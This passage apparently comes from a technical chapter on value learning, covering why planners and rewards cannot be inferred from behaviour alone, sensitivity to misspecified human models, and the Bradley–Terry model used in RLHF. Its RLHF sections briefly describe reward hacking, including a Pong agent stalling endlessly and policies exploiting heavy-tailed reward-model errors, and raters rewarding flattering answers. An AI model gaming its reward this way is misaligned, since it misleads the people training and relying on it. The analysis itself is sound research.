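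P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where P(p) is the probability of each planner before any evidence. A fixed human model, such as Boltzmann rationality with a known β, puts all of this probability on one planner. Without some P(p), the likelihood has no value and the machine cannot apply Bayes' rule.

### Five explanations of one routine

Suppose someone drinks coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends. Their friends think they prefer tea and take weekday coffee out of habit, like the earlier tea-lover with the coffee machine by the door. The table compares this explanation with four others that predict every cup equally well. The last column shows which drinks a robot would serve if it adopted each row's reward.

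| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Robot serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Coffee on weekdays regardless, the better drink at weekends | 1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Tea every day |
| Indifferent | Follows the routine regardless | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Always takes the better drink | 1 for following the routine, 0 for breaking it | Coffee on weekdays, tea at weekends |
| Anti-greedy | Always takes the worse drink | −1 for following the routine, 0 for breaking it | Tea on weekdays, coffee at weekends |
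| Reversed habit | Coffee on weekdays regardless, the worse drink at weekends | −1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Coffee every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each puts the whole routine into either the planner or the reward and leaves almost nothing in the other.

The robot can't protect itself by hedging. An earlier theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, shows that whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. If each drink is worth between −1 and 1, the most the robot can lose on a cup is 2. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and any other way of choosing between the drinks loses more under some reward function. Refusing to serve anything doesn't help, because some reward function makes that the worst option. Most of these reward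 functions are implausible, but the robot can't rule them out from the person's behaviour alone.

Researchers already knew that reward inference is ambiguous in other ways. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the best behaviour. Other ambiguity can be resolved by observation. Someone who walks to work through a park may like the park or may just want the shortest route, and an observer can find out by watching what they do when a shorter route opens. This works if the person reliably does what is best for them. If they might not, watching them in new situations doesn't settle which reward function they have. Suppose somebody moves the coffee machine and the person switches to tea on weekdays. This fits the friends' explanation, but it also fits the greedy one, with a slightly longer reward function that gives 1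 for coffee on weekdays when the machine is by the door and 1 for tea otherwise.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

That extra clause looks like a cheat, and the usual way to penalize cheats is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum because each is the policy plus a few extra lines. If the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long, and each extra step takes 100 bits, then no pair that fits is shorter than 999,900 bits, and a degenerate pair needs about 1,000,100. The reversed habit is longer than the habit only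 by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes the sizes of these effects but not the judgement that they are mistakes, and people disagree about such judgements between and within cultures. If the sensible explanation needs 20 extra bits to record these judgements, a prior that halves with every bit makes it about a million times less likely than a degenerate pair.

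People do plan, so the shortest program for their behaviour may itself contain a planner and a reward. If it does, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. But the reversed pair would still be almost as short as the sensible one, and the shortest program might not draw the line between mistakes and preferences where people would.

Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language where the program "0" outputs the habit explanation, that explanation counts as the simplest. The result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable, in which it takes few instructions to apply a planner, flip two signs, or turn a policy into a reward. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. To build a language that favours the right explanation, a designer would already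 have to know what kind of explanation is right. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either.

### Assumptions that no observation can establish

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. People must share some of them, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

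A designer could use those judgements as evidence and count whatever people call a mistake as one, but only by assuming that people usually report their wishes truthfully. Saying "I meant to have tea" is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner can produce that sentence along with the cup of coffee. The designer also has to decide whom to believe when people disagree, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

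The *New year, new research agenda post* proposes taking account of people's preferences about how they are modelled. The coffee drinker could then have a say in whether the robot treats weekday coffee as a habit. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are also values, and can conflict too. Somebody therefore has to decide when to stop appealing to further preferences.

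The designer could also look at how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will. Her calculation differs between the two cases even though the call is the same. To use that difference, the designer needs a way to tell which part of her brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's confidence.

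Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also looks at what happens in the brain. He describes a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule and presumably don't want fewer treats. Sotala suggests defining values through the brain's estimates of how rewarding things will be, which he thinks the brain partly stores as good or bad feelings about them. Because people can want things without liking them, as with compulsions, he gives priority to liking. He says this rests on intuition and needs more research.

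Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour assuming resource rationality, meaning that people's apparent mistakes come from using limited time and attention sensibly. Taking whatever is by the door saves a tired person from thinking. The assumption makes the anti-greedy planner very unlikely, since nobody saves effort by carefully finding the worst option. It is less clear whether the assumption rules out the greedy planner, which needs about as little computation as a planner can, so the designer would probably need to restrict the rewards too. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

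### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That does not rule out a person who always does the worst thing, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine is told what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

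They tested this with twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted, overconfident and randomly erring ones, who moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. The score was the reward a machine would collect by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The network averaged 67% when it assumed that everyone was optimal and 80% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It averaged 90% when it learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it started as an optimal planner and then adjusted itself and the rewards together.

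Without the optimal starting point, the average fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. For a simulated person who was optimal, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version with the optimal start, so a designer who checked only the predictions would have chosen it. This version also scored the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the network had put nearly everything about their behaviour into the planner and almost nothing into the reward, much like the indifferent pair.

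The successful versions depend on somebody supplying information from outside the observed behaviour, either what people wanted in the known tasks or the assumption that people come close to getting what they want. The learned planners were also imprecise. For the optimal person, they scored about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

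### Replacing the human model with a definition

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) tries to do without a separate model of human errors by defining mathematically what it is to have a goal. A person probably has the utility function U if U is simple and the person is good at achieving it:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person's policy)

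K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. Suppose the coffee drinker follows their routine for two weeks. Someone who tossed a coin every morning would match it with probability 1/2¹⁴, so the formula multiplies the weight of the goal "follow the routine" by 16,384. Every random policy does at least as well as the coffee drinker at breaking the routine, so the formula multiplies the weight of the opposite goal by only 1. The formula therefore distinguishes a goal from its opposite, which simplicity alone could not do.

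The formula also favours the greedy explanation. About 97% of random policies include at least four cups of tea in two weeks, so "drink tea" is multiplied by only 1.03. "Follow the routine" ranks higher unless its description is about 14 bits longer than that of "drink tea", and each further week raises that margin by about 7 bits. With a long enough record, the machine could conclude that people want to do exactly what they already do.

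PreDCA also has to find the person. It looks for agents that could have prevented the machine from existing, but these may include a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, so the designer adds further tests, such as a rough model of what a human is. The designer also supplies the description language and the distribution of random policies. The formula still assumes a mild form of rationality, because it favours goals that the person achieves better than chance would.

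Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, the proposal mentioned earlier in which a virtual copy of a person reports their values, avoids splitting the policy. The machine only has to predict what the copy would report, which is a question about behaviour, so the theorem about planners and rewards doesn't prevent this. The designer chooses the person and the imagined setting, and assumes that the final report describes what the person wants. If the copy made a mistake or went insane before reporting, a perfect prediction of its report would not reveal the problem.

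### If there is no utility function to find

All of these methods assume that people have a definite objective, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either choice is better, or that the two are equally good. If they were equally good, an extra $100 for moving would make moving the better choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

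They also argue that people often construct preferences when they need them, by comparing the options on values such as honesty or beauty and trying to weigh those values against each other. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. Spizzirri applies this to assistance games, where the robot can be unsure which utility function a person has but not whether they have one, because every candidate in Θ is a utility function.

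A designer could leave some options unranked, for example by scoring each value separately. Spizzirri replies that the machine still has to act, so it must use hidden weights for the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. An arbitrary choice seems less bad than he suggests, because if neither option is better, neither choice goes against the person's wishes. But the machine would have to remember its choices. Otherwise it might trade moving with the extra $100 for staying, and later trade staying for moving without the money. The person would then be $100 worse off, even though neither trade looked like a loss.

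De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about value learning. People can predict that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom without ever seeing the stranger react to one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about. Many wants come from more basic ones in this way. If catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her, apart from any other effects. So even a preference she forms on the spot can follow from stable values that a machine could learn.

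Like the other methods, this calculation needs a normative assumption, in this case that Miriam's wants fit together rationally. It also works best when a choice comes down to one basic value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can be useful approximations in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale, and serving drinks is probably such a task. For the person deciding whether to emigrate, freedom and security may both be basic values, and the calculation gives no answer until somebody decides how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

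## Testing how much error in the human model the design can bear

Behaviour alone cannot supply a human model, so the designer has to assume one, and real people will depart from it. Better psychology would steadily produce better machines if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred objective. But if a small error could lead to almost any objective, even a very accurate model would not protect against inferring a badly wrong one.

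Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem supporting each possibility. Their robot keeps only the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under its human model. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero for a perfect model, and about 0.07 if someone takes tea on 73% of mornings and the model predicts 55%.

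### A tiny error with a large effect

The pessimistic theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model, any set of observed actions, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state but whose true θ is far from the one the robot infers. The squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ.

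In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are worth more if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. The robot assumes the person is Boltzmann rational with β = 1. The person fits this model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case numbers extremely close to 1 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts. When the person then chooses 1, the robot infers that θ is near 1, although it is near 0.

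Suppose this quirk affects only the top trillionth of the scale. The person picks a number from that range about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But the robot is very unlikely to see such a choice first, and even if it did, a few dozen ordinary choices would lean towards low numbers and correct the robot's estimate. The theorem holds because its proof fits the quirk to the actions the robot has seen. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and doubt that it would arise in practice.

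### When the damage stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem averages over the data the person would actually produce:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The theorem requires the true and assumed policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some positive amount c, so it cannot have two peaks.

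With plenty of data, the bound holds because no model can fit the person's choices better on average than their true probabilities do. The assumed model's fit at the robot's θ can therefore exceed its fit at the true θ by at most the KL divergence. If the robot's θ is a distance D from the true one, the curvature makes the fit at the true θ worse than at the robot's θ by at least cD²/2. So cD²/2 cannot be larger than the divergence.

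This guarantee weakens as c shrinks. Let θ be how much more someone values tea than coffee, with β = 1. If θ can lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the expected squared error to about 0.1. If θ can lie between −5 and 5, c falls to about 0.007 and the limit rises to about 3. The limit is looser over the wider range because, when someone already chooses tea nearly every time, even a large change in θ barely changes how often they choose it.

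Log-concavity fails when the same action can indicate either a low θ or a high one. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees someone go up has two separate explanations, and a slight error in its model could make it switch from one to the other.

They also bound the KL divergence that particular biases can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

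2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, this comes to 1,200, which is far too large to be useful. The case for optimism therefore rests more on the experiments.

### Experiments with imperfect people

In the first experiment, simulated people crossed an 8 × 4 grid. They had to avoid lava, and could head for a distant goal worth θ = 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and were too keen on the distant goal, while others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the nearer square. The robot considered 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. In all three layouts, a small KL divergence led to a small error in θ.

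The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The parameter θ was the pad's horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their thrusters or were still learning to fly. The error in θ again grew gradually with the divergence.

Ten real people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before travelling far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the robot models of the human that mixed this network with a near-perfect pilot in varying proportions. The robot's error fell as the network's share of the mix rose.

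This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot had to infer only one number, and its models improved by moving directly towards the network that had generated the data. A designer who adds one bias at a time to a model can't do this, and could correct one error while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled out.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

A designer can also make a larger error by leaving out a bias altogether. Chan and colleagues simulated this in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the robot knew the person's bias, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made 30 steps of behaviour more informative than a perfectly rational person's. In the driving example described earlier, which had four possible reward functions, the robot typically gave the true one a probability of 0.25, the same as chance, when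 the driver planned seven steps ahead, and 0.50 when the driver planned only three.

These gains disappeared when the robot assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This error did more harm than any difference between biases.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with someone walking over ice to one of two rewards, a small one nearby at the bottom of a grid and a larger one further away at the top. The walker plans at most four steps ahead, so they ignore the top reward and head for the bottom one. A robot that assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

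Suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1, and the robot initially considers these values and the reverse equally likely. Ignoring distance and slips, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would choose the bottom with a probability of about e^−30. A robot that assumes this model would therefore give the truth a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion after seeing one trip to the bottom. It would have done better to keep its prior of 0.5. With β = 1, it would give the truth a probability of about 0.05.

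This does not contradict the optimistic theorem, because the KL divergence in the example is about 30 at β = 10, so the model was never close to the walker's behaviour. Chan and colleagues also found that the robot often did better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It did better than with Boltzmann rationality even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply. These results suggest that a designer should find out which biases people have before measuring any of them precisely.

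### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how a person can depart from three common human models without misleading a robot that has unlimited data. It uses two standards for whether the robot has been misled. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

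| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often in each state | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for random choice) | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |
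| Perfect choice | None | None |

By the weaker standard, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can learn from a tea-lover who takes tea on only 55% of mornings. The tea-lover who usually takes coffee out of habit breaks the condition, because their most frequent choice isn't the best one. A wrong β preserves the ranking because it only rescales the inferred rewards. This assumes that the robot has unlimited data and the rewards have no fixed scale. With a few observations and a short list of candidates, as in the walker example, β still affects how confident the robot becomes.

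None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics, the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward function.

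Suppose an early night is worth 2 to someone, while a late night is worth 990 at once and −1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the late night is worth 990 − 990 = 0, so the early night is better. If the person is slightly short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.98, the late night seems to be worth 990 − 980 = 10, so they usually stay out. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that late nights are better for this person.

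A mistake about the dynamics can have a similar effect. Imagine someone on ice who slips whenever they try to step right, moving straight right or along either of the two right-hand diagonals with equal probability. They value each diagonal move at 3 and the straight one at −3, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right is worth (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1 on average, so they usually go right. A robot that thinks they never slipped concludes that they like moving straight right. If it then acts for them on dry ground, it moves straight right and loses 3 at every step.

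The late-night example needs two enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If no reward could be larger than 10, the same mistake about the discount factor would change the value of a late night by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of these failures, provided the true one is still included. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, and this very strong restriction probably helps explain why their results were so stable.

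Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, someone who prefers tea by 0.01 is very close to someone who prefers coffee by 0.01, although they want opposite things. At β = 1 they would take tea on 50.25% and 49.75% of mornings respectively, so a tiny error in the model could lead the robot to mistake one for the other. This matters little for drinks, since the robot would lose only 0.01 per cup. The optimistic theorem also depends on log-concavity, and their stronger objection is that Hong and colleagues leave open how often that holds in ordinary cases.

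### Expecting lessons from people who are not teaching

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes people simply pursue their own goals, with a pragmatic robot, which assumes they choose actions to be informative.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, gives a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. The pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching and becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If grass is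 allowed and the person isn't teaching, the person will take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be certain and wrong.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The proof compares both pairs with a third, a literal robot and a person who isn't teaching. If that person starts teaching, the payoff cannot fall, because they would only change their behaviour in a way that helps. If the person still isn't teaching but a pragmatic robot replaces the literal one, the payoff cannot rise, because the literal robot was already the best response to that person.

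The test used data from 60 people who had moved around grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions, and reaching the goal earned 10 points. The participants received two cents per point. Some were told that another person would learn from their route, and that they would also be paid for the points that person earned. The robots had to work out which tiles were safe.

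As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest people vary in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for this, but letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't change its performance. These results are a reason for caution about the block-stacking robot described earlier, which relies on people to signal their goals in the way it expects.

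### Checks a designer can run

A designer can simulate people with known objectives and gradually strengthen one bias at a time, as Hong and colleagues did, to find when the robot starts to do serious harm. Chan and colleagues' results suggest covering many types of bias, even if the designer can only guess at their strengths. The simulations should also include people who teach, people who don't, and a mixture of both.

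The designer can then give the same data to several human models and compare the posteriors. After the habitual coffee drinker's seven coffees and three teas, the ordinary Boltzmann model assigned a probability close to 1 to the person preferring coffee, while the model that includes lasting habits did not. This disagreement is a good reason for the robot to ask before it throws out the tea. Agreement would be a weaker reason to act without asking, because all the models might share the same mistake.

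Designers can also check for behaviour that no candidate objective explains well. With β = 5, even the better of the two candidates gives only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of three or more wrong drinks in ten, so the model is almost certainly wrong. With β = 1 the chance is 53%, so nothing looks unusual, although the robot still misreads the habit. Allowing more reward functions also makes this check less sensitive. Skalse and Abate note that if any reward function is possible, the Boltzmann model can fit every policy that gives each action a nonzero chance, so no such policy would fail the check.

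Finally, the designer should measure regret as well as prediction accuracy. Milli and Dragan found that a human model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about what they want. In an extreme case, the network described earlier predicted moves well but earned almost no reward. Measuring regret requires knowing the true objective, which is difficult with real people, but the designer can assign them an objective and pay them for achieving it, as in the coloured-tile experiment. The designer should also test the robot in settings other than the ones it learned in, because a mistake like the one about the ice may do no harm until the ground is dry.

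## The Bradley–Terry model in language-model training

The Bradley–Terry model is the human model that language-model developers use most, and one of the simplest. It assumes that the odds that a rater prefers one output to another depend only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare two items at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked with it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The Elo rating system used in chess is a version of the same model.

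*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley–Terry model to teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. The researchers described their method as an instance of the assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

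### From comparisons to a trained language model

For a language model, a rater reads a prompt, such as a user's question, and marks the better of two outputs. The developers then train a neural network, the reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

They fit the scores by maximum likelihood, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. This means minimizing the logistic loss, which is a sum over all the comparisons:

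loss = −Σ log P(preferred output beats the other)

If the reward model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores that output 1 point lower, the comparison adds 1.31.

Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize

average score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the starting model's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Drift is a risk because the reward model's scores are least reliable for outputs unlike those the raters compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.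 They concluded that developers need to keep collecting comparisons throughout training.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty does not remove this risk when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose the starting model produces a garbled output once in a billion attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising that output's probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but only about 0.15 to the KL divergence.

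### Scores and win rates

With two options, the Boltzmann formula turns into the Bradley–Terry one:

exp(β × Q_A) / (exp(β × Q_A) + exp(β × Q_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q_A − Q_B)))

The reward model learns r = β × Q, so β disappears into the scale of the scores.

A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a win rate of 73%, and a gap of 2.2 to a win rate of 90%. Adding score gaps multiplies the odds. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and the model implies odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C.

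Developers rarely have enough data to measure a win rate directly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public arena in which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In reward modelling, each output usually appears in just one comparison, which isn't enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from a 99% one. If the network could score every output separately, training would widen the gap between winner and loser without limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. In practice the network has to give similar scores to similar texts, so each comparison also affects the scores of many other outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that the learned score gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that raters follow the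 Bradley–Terry model and the true scores vary smoothly.

### What the formula assumes about raters

The formula gives each output a single score that holds for every rater. Asking raters about separate qualities is one way to test this assumption. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time about which response was more helpful and 67% of the time about which was safer, but only 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference. This suggests that they disagreed partly about how much each quality mattered.

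A single score per response also can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it is trained on. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute such cycles to raters attending to different qualities in different comparisons. Developers need many judgements on all three pairs to detect a cycle, and could use the same judgements to check whether the odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

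Errors should depend only on the score gap and become very rare as it grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, because people sometimes make a mistake even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Under the ordinary formula, one wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss. With the allowance, no single click can add more than 3, so an accidental click is less likely to distort the reward model's other scores. Developers can estimate the right allowance by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

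The shape of the error curve is also an assumption. The Bradley–Terry curve comes from the Gumbel-distributed errors described earlier. Sun and colleagues note that normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, that of the Thurstone model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to improve one response to the level of another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts were more concentrated and had fewer extreme values than the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is only indirect evidence, because they pooled many different pairs, while the formula describes how judgements vary on a single pair.

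The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater couldn't compare. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) discarded comparisons when the rater was unsure. Suppose that 36 of 100 raters prefer A, 24 prefer B, and 40 are unsure. Discarding the unsure raters gives A a win rate of 60% and a score gap of 0.41, while splitting them evenly gives 56% and a gap of 0.24. Ties can be common. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) also let raters mark every option as bad, and handled this by adding an imaginary option with a score of 0.

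The order in which a rater sees two outputs should make no difference, and developers can check this by showing each pair in both orders. Length is harder to deal with. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based measures rewarded longer, more polished or more flattering answers, sometimes while factual errors went uncorrected. A developer could pad an answer with repetition and see whether raters like it more. But if raters prefer the padded answer, the comparisons alone can't show whether they value length or mistake it for quality. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in behaviour generally. Some training methods adjust for length, which amounts to assuming that at least part of the preference is a mistake.

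Finally, the formula needs an assumption about what raters are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose a robot is four steps from a goal worth 10 points and loses 1 point with each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The total reward in each clip is −2, so the formula predicts that raters will be indifferent, but most people would prefer the first clip.

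Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed scoring clips by regret, which here means how much worse the behaviour is than the best available from the same starting point. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The logistic formula then predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip. Scoring by regret requires the reward model to estimate what good behaviour would look like after the clip ends.

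Another approach is to change how raters judge. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to judge paths on a grid either by total reward or by regret before they compared them. The reward functions recovered from the people taught to use total reward performed comparatively poorly, so teaching raters a formula does not guarantee a good result. Raters of language models can similarly judge medical advice by how it reads or by what they expect to happen if somebody follows it.

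### How often raters agree

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77% of the time. Raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. Two raters who chose at random would agree half the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their raters on 38% of comparisons about sentiment and 46% of those about summaries, where random choice would have given 25%.

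These agreement rates alone don't test the formula. If two raters independently choose the better output with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% would therefore result if every pair had a win rate of about 84%, which is a gap of about 1.6. It would also result if 45% of pairs were obvious and raters guessed on the rest.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If every pair had the same win rate and the researchers were as reliable as the raters, the majority should agree with them about 78% of the time. If the pairs were either obvious or pure guesswork, taking the majority would not increase agreement. The result favours the first possibility, but it does not show that the disagreements were random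 errors. The numbers would be the same if 83% of raters sincerely preferred one summary and 17% the other.

In the same study, agreement rose from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The formula predicts fewer errors on easy comparisons, but it does not account for differences in proficiency, because a single scale of scores implies that every rater has the same β.

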